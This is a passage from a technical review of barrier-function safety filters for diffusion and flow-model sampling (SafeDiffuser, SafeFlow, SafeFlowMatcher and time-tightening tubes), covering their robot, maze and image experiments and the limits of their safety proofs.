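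The time-varying variant replaces h ≥ 0 with h ≥ σ(k), where the threshold σ starts at or below the value of h in the noise and rises to zero at the end. Gadginmath and colleagues developed this idea further in 2026. In the maze, the threshold acts like an obstacle that begins as a point and grows. With the curve that Xiao and colleagues chose, the obstacle covers almost nothing until about ten steps before the end. The theorem requires σ to end at exactly zero, but the obstacle stops about 0.3% short of full size, so the variant permits values of h down to −0.007.

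Waiting until late in sampling to apply the filter helps because neighbouring waypoints are close together by then and the filter usually pushes them to the same side. But if a nearly finished path runs through the middle of a round obstacle, the filter pushes the waypoints before the centre backward and those beyond it forward, which leaves a gap in the path.

A waypoint can get stuck behind a convex obstacle, such as a round one. Given unlimited time, small sideways movements would probably carry the waypoint around the edge, but a sampler has a limited number of steps. Xiao and colleagues nevertheless recommend the robust-safe method when all obstacles are convex and any that overlap form a convex shape together, because they argue that such obstacles create no traps.

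### Tests in a maze and on simulated robots

For the maze test, Xiao and colleagues trained a Diffuser model that generates plans of 384 waypoints in 256 denoising steps. They added two obstacles that were not in the training data, an ellipse and a superellipse, which resembles a rectangle with rounded corners. They compared the filter with truncation, which moves a violating value back to its limit, and with classifier guidance. The margins below are the lowest values of h in 100 runs. The unmodified model's margins are near −1, the value at the centre of an obstacle, so it planned paths almost straight through both. The score increases with the time a simulated robot spends near its target. The last column gives the share of plans with at least one trapped waypoint.

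| Method | Worst margin, ellipse | Worst margin, superellipse | Score | Seconds per step | Plans with a trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Diffuser | −0.983 | −0.894 | 1.598 | 0.006 | – |
| Truncation | 0.000 | −0.759 | 1.577 | 0.024 | – |
| Classifier guidance | −0.789 | −0.979 | 0.384 | 0.053 | – |
| Robust-safe, QP | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1.519 | 0.106 | 100% |
| Robust-safe, formula | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1.536 | 0.007 | 100% |
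| Relaxed-safe, formula | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1.544 | 0.007 | 36% |
| Time-varying, formula | 0.003 | 0.003 | 1.588 | 0.007 | 48% |
| Relaxed-safe, last ten steps only | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1.527 | 0.011 | 39% |

Every barrier variant kept all waypoints out of both obstacles, and the loss in score was smaller than the spread between runs. But the robust-safe method scored 1.519 even though all its plans contained a trap, so the score is a poor test of whether a plan is complete. The variants reduced the traps without eliminating them.

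The closed formula removed nearly all of the extra computing time. A complete plan takes about 27 seconds with the QP and less than two with the formula. The slowdown that Zhang and colleagues measured for SafeDiffuser, at 0.12 seconds per step, therefore comes mostly from using a general-purpose solver.

Xiao and colleagues also tested how late the filter can start. Filtering only the last step could leave violations, but filtering the last three was enough, and they used ten to be safe. Their settings help explain why so few steps were needed. They chose α = 1, and the theorem counts each denoising step as one unit of time, so αΔt = 1. At that value the barrier filter is the same as projection onto the linearised set, here with a margin of 0.01. If the software counts time the same way, the filter projects the plan at each step rather than steering it in gradually.

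The robot tests used two walking robots that had to keep their heads below a roof, and an arm with seven joints that had to stay within its joint limits. Each task also had a stricter rule that depended on speed, such as more headroom for a robot that is rising fast. Xiao and colleagues expected no local traps in walking and used only the robust-safe method. These are the results with the closed formula:

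| Task | Method | Worst margin, basic rule | Worst margin, speed rule | Score | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | Unmodified | −9.375 | −4.891 | 0.346 | 0.037 |
| | Truncation | 0.000 | not applicable | 0.286 | 0.105 |
| | Classifier guidance | −0.575 | −0.326 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| | Robust-safe | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.321 | 0.040 |
| Hopper | Unmodified | −2.180 | −1.862 | 0.455 | 0.038 |
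| | Truncation | 0.000 | not applicable | 0.436 | 0.046 |
| | Classifier guidance | −0.894 | −0.524 | 0.478 | 0.047 |
| | Robust-safe | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.464 | 0.040 |
| Robot arm | Unmodified | −0.057 | −0.065 | 0.650 | 0.038 |
| | Truncation | 0.000 | not applicable | 0.575 | 0.069 |
| | Classifier guidance | −0.050 | −0.053 | 0.800 | 0.075 |
| | Robust-safe | 0.093 | 0.002 | 0.800 | 0.039 |

Truncation handles the basic rules perfectly, because a height or an angle can simply be set back to its limit. It fails on the speed rules because they involve two quantities at once, with no obvious way to divide the change between them. The barrier filter needs only a gradient, and it met both kinds of rule. On the arm, it also raised the score, to 0.925 with the QP. Xiao and colleagues suggest that plans within the joint limits avoid collisions in the simulator.

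### A gain that grows toward the deadline

Instead of aiming for a point slightly inside the set, a filter can push harder as time runs out. Control engineers call a system prescribed-time safe if it reaches the allowed set by a time chosen in advance, wherever it starts. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Flow Matching*, apply this idea to flow models in a method called SafeFlow. Let t be the fraction of sampling completed, from 0 at pure noise to 1 at the output. The condition for each waypoint is:

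∇h·(v + u) ≥ −φ·h

Inside the allowed set, the gain φ is constant and the condition is the ordinary barrier condition. Outside, φ grows with t and becomes infinite at t = 1, fast enough that its integral is also infinite. Because the violation |h| shrinks at least as fast as e^(−∫φ dt), it reaches exactly zero by t = 1.

One gain that qualifies is φ = 1/(1 − t). With k steps left, a filter with this gain removes 1/k of the remaining violation. A point at −3 with ten steps left must reach at least −2.7, then −2.4, and so on up to zero on the last step. With the constant gain αΔt = 0.2, the same point could still be at −0.32 after the ten steps. The required push doesn't grow with the gain here, because the violation shrinks as fast as the gain rises.

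Dai and colleagues prove that a flow with a valid barrier of this kind always ends in a safe plan. Their definition of a valid barrier already includes the condition that the finished plan be safe, so they partly assume what they prove. The exponential bound is a better reason to believe the result, provided a suitable correction exists at every moment. With several constraints, the definition also requires that a single correction can satisfy all of them at once.

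SafeFlow was tested in simulation with 1,000 trials per task. In the first task, a robot crossed a plane with obstacles. SafeFlow's plans were all collision-free, while the same flow model without the filter avoided collisions in only 11% of trials. Each plan took 0.38 seconds with the filter and 0.26 without it. In the second task, a seven-joint arm had to avoid obstacles absent from its training data. SafeFlow again had no collisions, while the unfiltered model had a safety rate of 14%, but planning took almost three times as long with the filter. The filter slightly increased the KL divergence between the end positions and the data in the first task, from 0.027 to 0.029. In the arm task, the divergence rose from 0.023 to 0.061.

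In the same tests, SafeDiffuser's three variants produced safe plans in only 5% to 16% of the navigation trials and 39% to 69% of the arm trials. Dai and colleagues blame the randomness of diffusion and the use of barrier functions on samples that start outside the allowed set, a problem they say earlier work overlooked. Neither explanation is convincing. Xiao and colleagues discuss starting outside the set at length and designed SafeDiffuser around it. Dai and colleagues also applied their own barrier to a diffusion model, and it was safe in every trial despite the randomness.

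The robust-safe variant did worse in navigation than the unmodified diffusion model, at 5% against 11%. Slow convergence alone would not explain this. Traps might, if the collision check counts the line between two waypoints, because a jump across an obstacle would then be a collision even when both waypoints are safe. Zhang and colleagues measured no violations when they ran SafeDiffuser in their mazes, so the low rates probably reflect the set-up or how collisions were counted more than a failure to clear the obstacles.

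A later flow method, *SAD-Flower*, corrects plans during sampling for the robot's action limits and its dynamics as well as for obstacles.

### Predicting first and correcting afterward

The methods so far correct intermediate paths that the robot will never follow. *SafeFlowMatcher* (Yang, Jang and Han, 2025) argues that these corrections are unnecessary, since only the finished path has to be safe, and that they cause the traps. *Safe Streaming Flow Planning by Aligning Generation with Execution* similarly objects that repeatedly correcting noisy paths takes a lot of computation and shifts the distribution.

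SafeFlowMatcher therefore separates the two jobs. In the prediction phase, the flow model runs from noise to a complete path with no filter, usually in a single large step. The path is rough and may cross obstacles. In the correction phase, the sampler starts from this path instead of from noise and resets t to 0. It then moves the path with the velocity

β·(1 − t)·v(x, t) + u

Here v is the model's velocity, β is a constant and u is the safety correction. A flow model's velocity is roughly the distance from the current path to the predicted finished path, divided by the time left, 1 − t. Multiplying by 1 − t cancels that division and leaves a steady pull toward the model's prediction. Yang and colleagues show that the initial error shrinks roughly as e^(−βt), under assumptions about the prediction error such as symmetry around zero. At β = 2, their setting for the maze, about 14% of the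 initial error remains at the end.

The barrier condition in the correction phase sets a different speed of approach. Let d = δ − h be the amount by which a waypoint falls short of a small safety margin δ. After an initial period in which slack variables relax the condition, h must rise at a rate of at least

α·dʳ, with r between 0 and 1

With r = 1, this would be the ordinary condition, under which d shrinks exponentially and never reaches zero. With a smaller exponent, the required speed falls off more slowly than the distance. The quantity d^(1−r) then decreases at a constant rate of at least α(1 − r), so it reaches zero at a definite time. Yang and colleagues prove that the waypoint reaches the margin no later than

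T = t_w + d^(1−r) / [α·(1 − r)]

and stays within it from then on. Here t_w is the time when the relaxation ends, and d is the shortfall at that time. With α = 4, r = 0.5 and d = 0.25, a waypoint arrives at most 0.25 time units after t_w. The formula also shows why prediction helps, since a path that starts close to the allowed set needs less time to enter it.

However, the formula doesn't guarantee safety at the settings Yang and colleagues used in the maze. With α = 0.5 and r = 0.9, the denominator is 0.05. For a waypoint on the edge of an obstacle, with a margin of δ = 0.01, the bound is 12.6 time units after t_w, but the whole correction phase lasts only one. The measured margins were still good, so the software may count time differently from the theorem, for instance as one unit per step.

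Yang and colleagues compared the methods in 100 maze runs with two obstacles and 256 sampling or correction steps. They used the closed formula throughout and retrained or reran every competing method. They also built a version that filters ordinary flow sampling from the first step, as SafeDiffuser does for diffusion. Their definition of a local trap is broader than that of Xiao and colleagues because it counts any large jump between neighbouring waypoints, even away from an obstacle's edge.

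| Method | Worst margin | Score | Plans with a trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and correction without a barrier | −0.904 | 1.632 | 0% |
| SafeDiffuser, robust-safe | 0.010 | 1.435 | 100% |
| SafeDiffuser, relaxed-safe | 0.010 | 1.442 | 72% |
| SafeDiffuser, time-varying | −0.003 | 1.506 | 69% |
| Filtered flow, robust-safe | 0.010 | 1.138 | 100% |
| Filtered flow, relaxed-safe | 0.010 | 1.401 | 12% |
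| Filtered flow, time-varying | −0.002 | 1.350 | 41% |
| SafeFlowMatcher without relaxation | 0.010 | 1.622 | 2% |
| SafeFlowMatcher | 0.010 | 1.632 | 0% |

SafeDiffuser's margins were close to those Xiao and colleagues reported, which is further evidence that its waypoints clear the obstacles. The time-varying variant's result was slightly negative, but within the −0.007 that its threshold permits.

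The table also separates the effects of prediction and relaxation. Without relaxation, a barrier on ordinary flow sampling trapped every plan, but the same flow model with prediction and correction trapped only 2%. Most of the reduction therefore comes from starting from a complete path, and relaxation removes the few traps that remain.

SafeFlowMatcher is also faster than SafeDiffuser, but only because it works with fewer steps. Both take about 4.7 milliseconds per step. With four correction steps, SafeFlowMatcher still produced safe plans in every run and took 0.023 seconds per plan, while SafeDiffuser took 1.208 seconds with 256 steps.

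The method is more sensitive to its settings than the main result suggests. A larger β makes paths smoother, but above about 2 it distorts them, and at 3 the score falls to 1.572. Without the factor 1 − t, the score drops as the number of correction steps grows. Adding prediction steps did not reliably raise the score, which fell from 1.632 with one step to 1.404 with eight, then returned to 1.632 with sixteen. Yang and colleagues don't explain the dip. For a robot arm that stacks blocks, one prediction step and 999 correction steps produced a failed path, while 600 prediction steps and 400 correction steps produced a safe and complete one.

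On the simulated robots, SafeDiffuser, the filtered flow and SafeFlowMatcher all satisfied the constraints. SafeFlowMatcher had the highest score in each task: 0.331 in Walker2D against 0.283 for SafeDiffuser, 0.917 in Hopper against 0.435, and 0.76 in block stacking against 0.72. The difference in block stacking is smaller than the spread between runs. The filtered flow, which uses the same trained network as SafeFlowMatcher, scored 0.675 in Hopper, so about half of the gain in that task comes from replacing the diffusion model with a flow model.

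## What does a constraint that tightens during sampling add?

SafeDiffuser's time-varying variant enlarges the allowed set until it contains the starting noise, then shrinks it back during sampling. The sample therefore starts inside the set, and the filter only has to keep it there. Gadginmath and colleagues generalized this idea and tested it on images and physical simulations as well as robot plans.

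### The relaxed barrier

The method adds a relaxation ε to the barrier function:

h̃(x, k) = h(x) + ε(k)

At the first step, ε is large enough to make h̃ positive at the starting noise. It shrinks as sampling proceeds and is zero at the output. The points with h̃ ≥ 0 form a tube that narrows to exactly C. The filter applies the usual barrier condition to h̃ instead of h:

h(xₖ₋₁) + ε(k−1) ≥ (1 − αΔt)·[h(xₖ) + ε(k)]

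If every step satisfies this condition, the output satisfies the constraint, whether or not the allowed set is convex.

If ε falls evenly to zero, a point on the edge of the tube must make the same progress as under SafeFlow's gain of 1/(1 − t). The two methods differ when a sample is ahead of schedule. Suppose a sample starts at h = −3 with ten steps left and reaches −1 with eight left. SafeFlow still requires the next step to remove an eighth of the remaining violation. The tube's edge is then at −2.4, so the tube filter allows the sample to stay where it is if αΔt is at least 0.22.

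Gadginmath and colleagues propose three schedules, where ε₀ is the starting relaxation:

- Linear: ε₀·(k/K)
- Exponential: ε₀·(e^(λk/K) − 1)/(e^λ − 1)
- Polynomial: ε₀·(k/K)ᵖ

The linear schedule tightens at a constant rate. The exponential one tightens faster at the start, and more so for a larger λ. The polynomial schedule also does most of its tightening early when p is above 1. At p = 3, only 12.5% of the relaxation remains halfway through sampling, compared with 18% for the exponential schedule at λ = 3. Gadginmath and colleagues describe the polynomial schedule with p above 1 as tightening mostly late, but their formula would need a p below 1 for that.

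Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Constricting Tubes for Prescribed-Time Safe Control*, apply the same tube to machines whose corrections are limited in size. The tube must not tighten faster than the machine can raise h. With the linear schedule, the shortest workable deadline is the starting violation divided by the slowest rate at which the largest correction can raise h anywhere in the tube. For example, if the violation is 12 and the rate is 3 per second, the deadline must be at least four seconds. They present keeping corrections bounded as an advantage over methods whose gain becomes infinite at the deadline. SafeFlow is a partial exception because the correction it requires does not grow with its gain.

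### The algorithm

The sampler first draws the starting noise and computes its violation. It sets ε₀ to that violation plus a small margin c, so that rounding errors cannot put the starting point outside the tube. Each step then runs as follows:

1. Draw the noise ξₖ for this step.
2. Multiply it by gₖ·√Δt to get the distance and direction in which it will move the point.
3. Compute h̃ at the current point.
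4. Find the smallest correction u that satisfies the barrier condition, given the model's drift and the noise already drawn.
5. Move the point by the drift, the correction and the noise together.
6. Lower k by one, and return the point as the output when k reaches 0.

Because the noise is drawn before the filter acts, the filter can cancel even extreme noise values, which would sometimes exceed any fixed safety margin. In step 4, the filter uses a linear approximation of h̃.

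The published settings are hard to reconcile with the results. Gadginmath and colleagues give α = 0.5 and time steps of 0.005 to 0.01, so h̃ may fall by at most 0.5% per step. If a sample is on the edge of C with 50 of 100 steps left and stays there, h̃ falls by 2% on the next step. This is four times the limit, so the filter pushes a sample that needs no correction. Over a whole run, h̃ could fall by only about 39%. A starting margin of 0.1 would leave h at 0.06 or more, but in one of the experiments h cannot exceed 0.001. Either the software allows a faster fall than the paper specifies, or some steps broke the exact condition.

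*Capability Composition in Heterogeneous Teams via Barrier-Guided Diffusion Sampling* (2026) modifies this sampler for robot teams. The modified sampler evaluates the barrier on an estimate of the finished path rather than on the noisy draft, and checks each correction against the true condition instead of the linear approximation. If a correction fails, the sampler computes a new one from the point that the failed correction would reach. After a set number of failures, it applies the last correction anyway, and the guarantee no longer holds.

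### What is new compared with SafeDiffuser

The time-varying condition h ≥ σ(k), which Xiao and colleagues published in 2023, describes the same tube with ε = −σ. Their algorithm also takes the noisy step first and then corrects it. They used a constant gain of 1 in the maze, although Gadginmath and colleagues write that SafeDiffuser relies on a gain that grows without limit near the end of sampling. SafeFlow does rely on such a gain.

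Gadginmath and colleagues introduce an explicit family of schedules that scale with each sample's own violation and spread the tightening over the whole run. SafeDiffuser's theorem already allowed such schedules, but in its maze test nearly all the tightening happened in the last ten steps. Gadginmath and colleagues also prove safety for a sampler with finite steps, bound how far the filter can shift the output distribution, and apply the method to images. They did not run SafeDiffuser on any of their tasks, so no experiment directly measures the benefit of tightening earlier.

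### Why correct early?

An image sampler sets the layout of a picture while the noise is strong and fills in detail as the noise fades. If a filter starts moving some pixels toward a picture of a window early on, the network can still arrange the walls and furniture around it, whereas a filter that acts only at the end pastes the window into a finished room.

Early corrections are also harder to detect statistically, because a small extra push looks much like an ordinary random draw when the noise is strong. In Gadginmath and colleagues' bound on the KL divergence, each correction contributes ‖u‖²/gₖ², so the same correction adds 100 times as much when the noise is a tenth as strong. This argument does not apply to deterministic samplers, where gₖ = 0, but the one about layout still does.

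*Constrained Posterior Sampling* (2024), a method for time series, also tightens its constraints step by step, but it enforces them only lightly at first because the sample then contains little signal. Early corrections may do little harm partly because the network can still undo them.

### Trajectories that obey equations

The first experiment used the Lorenz system, three equations whose solutions trace a butterfly-shaped path and are very sensitive to their starting point. Gadginmath and colleagues trained a diffusion model on simulated paths, then had it generate ten seconds of motion at once, as 1,000 moments with three coordinates each. The barrier compared the speed between neighbouring moments with the speed that the equations require:

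h(x) = 0.001 − (average squared difference between the two speeds)

The starting noise needed a relaxation of about 16, or 16,000 times the tolerance. With the linear schedule, the finished path met the tolerance and closely followed the numerical solution. The unfiltered model also produced a butterfly-shaped path, but it was the wrong path for the given starting point, an error not visible in the overall shape.

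The correction was largest in the first fifth of sampling, where ‖u‖² peaked at 130 to 140, and was close to zero after the first two fifths. This fits the case for early correction, since sampling needed little further correction once the filter had set its general direction.

The physical meaning of the tolerance is unclear. With the formula as published, random noise should miss the target by about 60,000, because independent values only 0.01 seconds apart imply very high speeds. The paper reports 16, so the software probably rescales the quantities. The rule also limits an average, so one moment could contribute a squared error of 1 if all the others were exact. In a chaotic system, that error can grow and take the sample far from the true path. The paper plots one example that closely matches the true solution, but it does not report the average distance from the true solution over many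 samples.

### Windows and colours in bedroom pictures

For images, Gadginmath and colleagues used an existing diffusion model that generates bedrooms at 256 by 256 pixels. They required a patch of 50 by 70 pixels to match a reference picture of a window. Each constrained pixel p had its own barrier and relaxation:

hₚ(x) = 0.005 − m(p)·‖xₚ − x*ₚ‖²

Here xₚ holds the pixel's red, green and blue values, each between −1 and 1, and x*ₚ holds the reference values. The weight m(p) is 1 inside the patch and fades to 0 near its edge, so the model can blend the window into the wall. Where the weight is 1, a colour may lie at most 0.07 from its reference. Since each barrier depends on one pixel, the QP splits into 3,500 small problems, each with a closed-form solution.

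The window appeared in the right place with both 50 and 200 sampling steps. The rest of the room looked worse with 50, so the constraint can hold even when the picture around it is poor. A constraint on one patch can also change the whole picture. In another test, the reference was a pair of red pillows surrounded by white, and the model generated mostly light-toned rooms to match.

To compare schedules, the team generated 500 pictures with each schedule and 500 without a filter. They covered the window area before measuring quality and diversity, so both scores apply only to the rest of the room. FID here measures the distance from the unfiltered pictures. The Vendi score estimates how many clearly different pictures a set contains. The linearisation error is the largest gap at any step between the actual h̃ and its linear prediction, measured from one fixed starting noise.

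| Schedule | Relaxation left halfway | Largest linearisation error | FID | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | – | – | 7.35 |
| Linear | 50% | 7.42 | 47.09 | 6.62 |
| Exponential, λ = 1.5 | 32% | 10.04 | 47.22 | 6.64 |
| Exponential, λ = 3 | 18% | 5.81 | 47.22 | 6.66 |
| Polynomial, p = 3 | 12.5% | 22.69 | 47.20 | 6.65 |

The choice of schedule made almost no difference to quality or diversity. Gadginmath and colleagues recommend the exponential schedule with λ of at least 3 because it had the smallest linearisation error. They attribute the polynomial schedule's large error to late tightening, but that schedule had tightened the most by the halfway point. Ranking the schedules by error also doesn't match ranking them by how early they tighten, and the errors were measured from a single starting noise. The test is therefore weak evidence for any schedule, and it didn't include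 one that tightens late.

All four filtered sets kept about 90% of the unfiltered diversity. Gadginmath and colleagues attribute the loss to the shared window, since fewer kinds of room suit it. They also conclude that the filter preserved quality outside the patch, but this is harder to judge from FID, which is rarely zero even for two samples of 500 from the same model. The paper doesn't report the FID between two such samples as a baseline. The kernel inception distance, a related measure, averages zero when two distributions are the same. Here it was about 0.010, with a standard error of 0.002, so the rooms around the window changed measurably.

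The filter added about 33 milliseconds, or 13%, to the computing time. The paper describes this figure both as time per step and as time per sample. Time per step is more plausible, because otherwise the unfiltered model would have to complete 200 steps in about a quarter of a second. At 33 milliseconds per step, a picture would take roughly 6.6 seconds longer. The team used a general-purpose solver, so the closed formula could probably remove most of the added time.

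They compared the tube with projection on a colour constraint. The lower third of the picture had to be close to black, with the requirement strictest at the bottom and fading to nothing at the top of that region. Projection at every step, following Zampini and colleagues, produced a flat black band that looked like tape across the picture. The tube produced dark furniture that fit the room and, with a weaker constraint toward light brown, a brown carpet. All these pictures satisfied their constraints, and the difference is what one would expect if gradual tightening gives the network time to adapt. But the comparison uses single pictures and reports no quality scores. The test also used a pixel model, whereas Zampini and colleagues designed their method for a model that works on compressed codes.

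A further test allowed the patch to match either of two windows. The allowed set is then not convex, because a blend of the two windows matches neither. The natural barrier is the larger of the two individual barriers, but its gradient jumps where they are equal, which could make the correction switch back and forth. The team replaced the maximum with a smooth approximation:

h(x) = (1/β)·log(e^(β·h_A(x)) + e^(β·h_B(x)))

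The gradient of this function is a weighted mix of the two separate gradients. Within a few steps, nearly all the weight moved to one window, and the filter then steered each pixel toward it. Different starting noise led to different windows, and the chosen one always met the tolerance. The approximation exceeds the true maximum by at most log 2/β, so a small positive value does not strictly prove a match. The bedroom model could also easily have drawn either window itself.

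These constraints all fixed the colours of particular pixels and did not concern meaning. The window appeared because its exact colours were part of the rule. Attempts to use classifiers as barriers often failed, and a version for compressed codes produced only a blurred window.

### Switching the filter off early

If early correction were enough, the filter could stop partway through sampling. Gadginmath and colleagues tested this on the window patch with the linear schedule. They used the same noise in each run and let the model finish without the filter.

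| Share of sampling left when the filter stopped | Result in the patch |
|---|---|
| 5% | The full window, with no visible difference from constant filtering |
| 30% | The window and its view, but without the thin bars across the glass |
| 60% | A dark frame in the right place, but no view |
| 90% | An unrelated headboard |

The filter therefore settles position and large shapes early but must stay active to preserve fine detail. Gadginmath and colleagues take the first row as evidence that the correction is nearly zero by the end. The row supports this only for the last 5% of sampling, because the loss of the thin bars shows that corrections still mattered when between 30% and 5% of sampling remained. The comparison was also visual, so it could have missed pixels outside the tolerance. In addition, the theorem requires the filter to act on every step.

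The result also limits the argument for correcting early. In SafeDiffuser's maze, filtering only the last three steps was enough to clear the obstacles, whereas here filtering only the first tenth of sampling left the constraint with no visible effect on the output. Late control makes a sample meet an exact constraint, while early control gives the network time to fit the rest of the output around it.

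### Smoother robot movements

The last experiment used Push-T, a simulated task in which a robot arm pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. An existing model, Diffusion Policy, generates a short sequence of positions for the arm to follow. Sharp changes between these positions can strain a real robot's motors or make it lose control of the block. The barrier limited the average squared change in direction and spacing:

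h(x) = 1.5 − (1/S)·Σ‖aₛ₊₁ − 2aₛ + aₛ₋₁‖²

Here aₛ is the planned position at moment s, and S is 15. The expression inside the sum is zero when three neighbouring positions are evenly spaced on a straight line. These are the averages over 100 episodes:

| Method | Sampling steps | Reward | Violations per episode | Milliseconds per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 100 | 0.92 | 14 | 47 |
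| Diffusion Policy, fast sampler | 10 | 0.90 | 19 | 5 |
| Diffusion Policy with the tube filter | 100 | 0.92 | 0 | 63 |

The filter removed every violation without lowering the reward. It increased planning time by 34%, to 63 milliseconds, which is still fast enough for a robot that updates its commands ten times a second. Because the rule limits an average, a plan may still contain one sharp turn if the rest is smooth. The rule also doesn't cover the transition from one plan to the next.

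The experiment doesn't show that smooth plans require a tightening tube. The allowed set here is convex, so projecting the finished plan onto it would also have removed every violation. Gadginmath and colleagues did not test this simpler method, so it is unclear whether it would have kept the same reward.

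## What do the guarantees prove, and where do they stop?

Most of the barrier filters described so far left no violations in their developers' tests. Tests cover only the samples drawn, so researchers also prove theorems about every possible sample. Each theorem depends on assumptions that the published software does not always meet.

### Noise that the filter cannot see

A robot's filter knows where the robot is but not how the next gust of wind will push it. Clark (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, adapted the barrier condition to this case by applying it to the average rate at which h changes:

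average rate of change of h ≥ −h

Clark's theorem stated that a system that starts in the allowed set and always meets this condition stays in that set forever with probability 1. Several later papers relied on the theorem. Clark then helped refute it in *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023).

Their counterexample is Brownian motion, in which a point moves by noise alone. The allowed set is x ≥ 0, with h(x) = x. The average rate of change of h is zero, which is more than −x whenever x is positive, so the condition holds throughout the inside of the set. But a point that starts at x = 1 has a 32% chance of crossing zero by time 1 and a 92% chance by time 100, because the condition limits only the average change and noise can still move individual paths below zero.

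Clark divided time into intervals in which h was alternately above and below a chosen level, and proved a bound for each interval in turn. But once a Brownian path reaches a level, it crosses that level infinitely often in the period immediately after, however short. The induction can therefore go through infinitely many intervals without advancing beyond a single instant.

So and colleagues repaired the result with the reciprocal B = 1/h, which becomes infinite at the edge. If B stays finite, the point stays inside. Let μ be the average rate of change of h and σ the strength of the noise in h. By Itô's rule, the calculus rule for noisy motion, the average rate of change of B is −μ/h² + σ²/h³. They proved that the system stays safe with probability 1 if this rate never exceeds a(h), where a is an increasing function that is zero at h = 0. Rearranged, the requirement is:

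μ ≥ σ²/h − h²·a(h)

Near the edge, the last term approaches zero and the first grows without limit. With σ = 1, h must rise at a rate of about 10 when h = 0.1 and about 100 when h = 0.01. Brownian motion has μ = 0, so it doesn't meet this condition.

A correction that grows without limit near the edge keeps a point inside only if it grows fast enough. With σ = 1 and an inward drift of 1/√h, a point can still reach the edge, as So and colleagues show, even though the drift becomes infinite there. A drift of c/h keeps the point inside if c is at least one half.

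Even the repaired condition gives certainty only in continuous time. Suppose h(x) = x, σ = 1 and a step lasts 0.01. At x = 0.1, a drift of 10 moves the point to 0.2 on average, but the noise in that step has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the point has about a 2.3% chance of landing outside the set. Because Gaussian noise is unbounded, any finite correction chosen before the noise is known leaves some chance of failure.

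### Accepting a small chance of failure

An engineer can instead choose how much risk to accept. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres, Werner and colleagues, 2025) requires each step to satisfy the barrier condition with probability at least 1 − δ. If every step does so, a run of K steps stays in the allowed set with probability at least (1 − δ)ᴷ. With δ = 0.001, this lower bound is 90% for 100 steps and 77% for 256. To reach 99% over 100 steps, δ has to be about 0.0001.

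The safety margin needed for a small δ depends on how much the engineer knows about the noise. If h is linear and the noise is Gaussian, then for δ = 0.0001 the mean of the next value of h must exceed the required value by 3.7 standard deviations. Mestres and colleagues also give a condition that needs only the mean and variance of the next value of h. Because this condition must work for every distribution with that mean and variance, the margin rises to √((1 − δ)/δ) standard deviations, or about 100 for the same δ. When the mean and variance are unknown, their filter can use recorded disturbances. The safety probability is then guaranteed only with some confidence, because the recordings may be unrepresentative.

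Mestres and colleagues also note that under unbounded noise, the state will eventually leave the allowed set if the controller depends only on the state. This requires the set to be bounded. In a set such as x ≥ 0, a filter can keep moving the state away from the edge, so the state may never leave, though this isn't certain. The finite horizon matters more for a sampler, because sampling stops after K steps and the engineer can choose δ accordingly.

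### Noise that the filter sees first

A sampler can avoid this compromise because it draws the noise before choosing the correction. Gadginmath and colleagues use this order to prove their safety theorem for the tube in three steps. As before, h̃ is the barrier plus the relaxation ε, and αΔt is at most 1.

1. At the start, ε is large enough that h̃ ≥ 0.
2. If h̃ ≥ 0 at step k and the filter meets the barrier condition, then h̃ at the next step is at least (1 − αΔt)·h̃, which is also zero or more.
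3. At the output, ε = 0, so h̃ = h and therefore h(x₀) ≥ 0.

The proof doesn't use probability, so it holds for every possible sequence of noise values. It also holds if the network is inaccurate. But it assumes that the filter meets the exact condition at every step, and it doesn't show how to find a correction that meets it.

Keeping a noisy sample in the set with certainty still requires corrections of unlimited size. When a point is on the edge of a fixed set and the noise pushes it straight out, the filter needs a velocity of gₖ·|ξₖ|/√Δt to cancel the push. Cutting the step length to a hundredth makes this velocity ten times as large. If an engineer caps the correction, a large enough noise value will push the point out of the set. In continuous time, Gadginmath and colleagues prove invariance only for samplers without noise. They note that the noisy case would need the mathematics of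 reflected motion, and they do not address it.

### Violations that shrink but never reach zero

The induction starts from a point inside the tube. SafeDiffuser's basic variant has no tube and starts outside the allowed set, so its guarantee also needs a proof that each waypoint enters the set. With each step counted as one unit of time, the 2023 version by Xiao and colleagues proves that the violation after N steps is at most its starting size times e^(−αN), a bound that never reaches zero.

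Suppose a waypoint starts at the centre of a round obstacle with a radius of one metre, where h = −1. With α = 0.2 and 20 steps, the condition allows a final value of h = −e⁻⁴, or −0.018. At that value, the waypoint is still 9 millimetres inside the obstacle.

To close the gap, Xiao and colleagues argued that the noise gives a waypoint near the edge some chance p of jumping inside at each step. The chance that it jumps inside at least once in j steps is 1 − (1 − p)ʲ, which approaches 1 as j grows. They did not estimate p. If p were 0.1, a waypoint would enter within 50 steps with a probability of 99.5%. But if 20 waypoints each had that probability independently, all of them would enter within 50 steps only about 90% of the time.

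The ICLR 2025 version by Xiao and colleagues no longer needs this argument, because it steers h toward the margin γ instead of zero. In the example above, γ must be at least as large as the remaining gap, (γ + 1)·e⁻⁴, so the smallest sufficient value is about 0.019. The maze settings of γ = 0.01, α = 1 and N = 256 easily meet the corresponding condition. Since h is never below −1 in the maze, five steps would be enough.

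These settings also help explain the tiny violations in the 2023 results. If the first version used the same α, the leftover violation after 256 steps would be about 10⁻¹¹¹, far too small for the software to register. The reported values include −2.384 × 10⁻⁷ and −4.768 × 10⁻⁷, which match 2⁻²² and 2⁻²¹ in size. Powers of two like these are typical of rounding in 32-bit arithmetic, so Xiao and colleagues were probably right to suspect computation errors.

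The 2025 proof by Xiao and colleagues still has a weakness because it treats denoising as smooth motion, whose velocity is the limit of (change in position)/Δt as Δt shrinks. With fresh noise at every step, the change is proportional to √Δt, so the ratio grows instead of converging. Working with finite steps recovers the result. If the exact discrete condition holds, each step multiplies the gap by at most 1 − αΔt, which is never larger than e^(−αΔt), so the margin in the theorem is still sufficient.

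### The exact condition and its linear approximation

The tube theorem assumes the exact barrier condition, but the published algorithm solves a linear approximation of it. The algorithm predicts the next value of h from the slope at the current point, leaving out curvature. For a step that changes position by Δx, the error is about half the curvature of h times ‖Δx‖².

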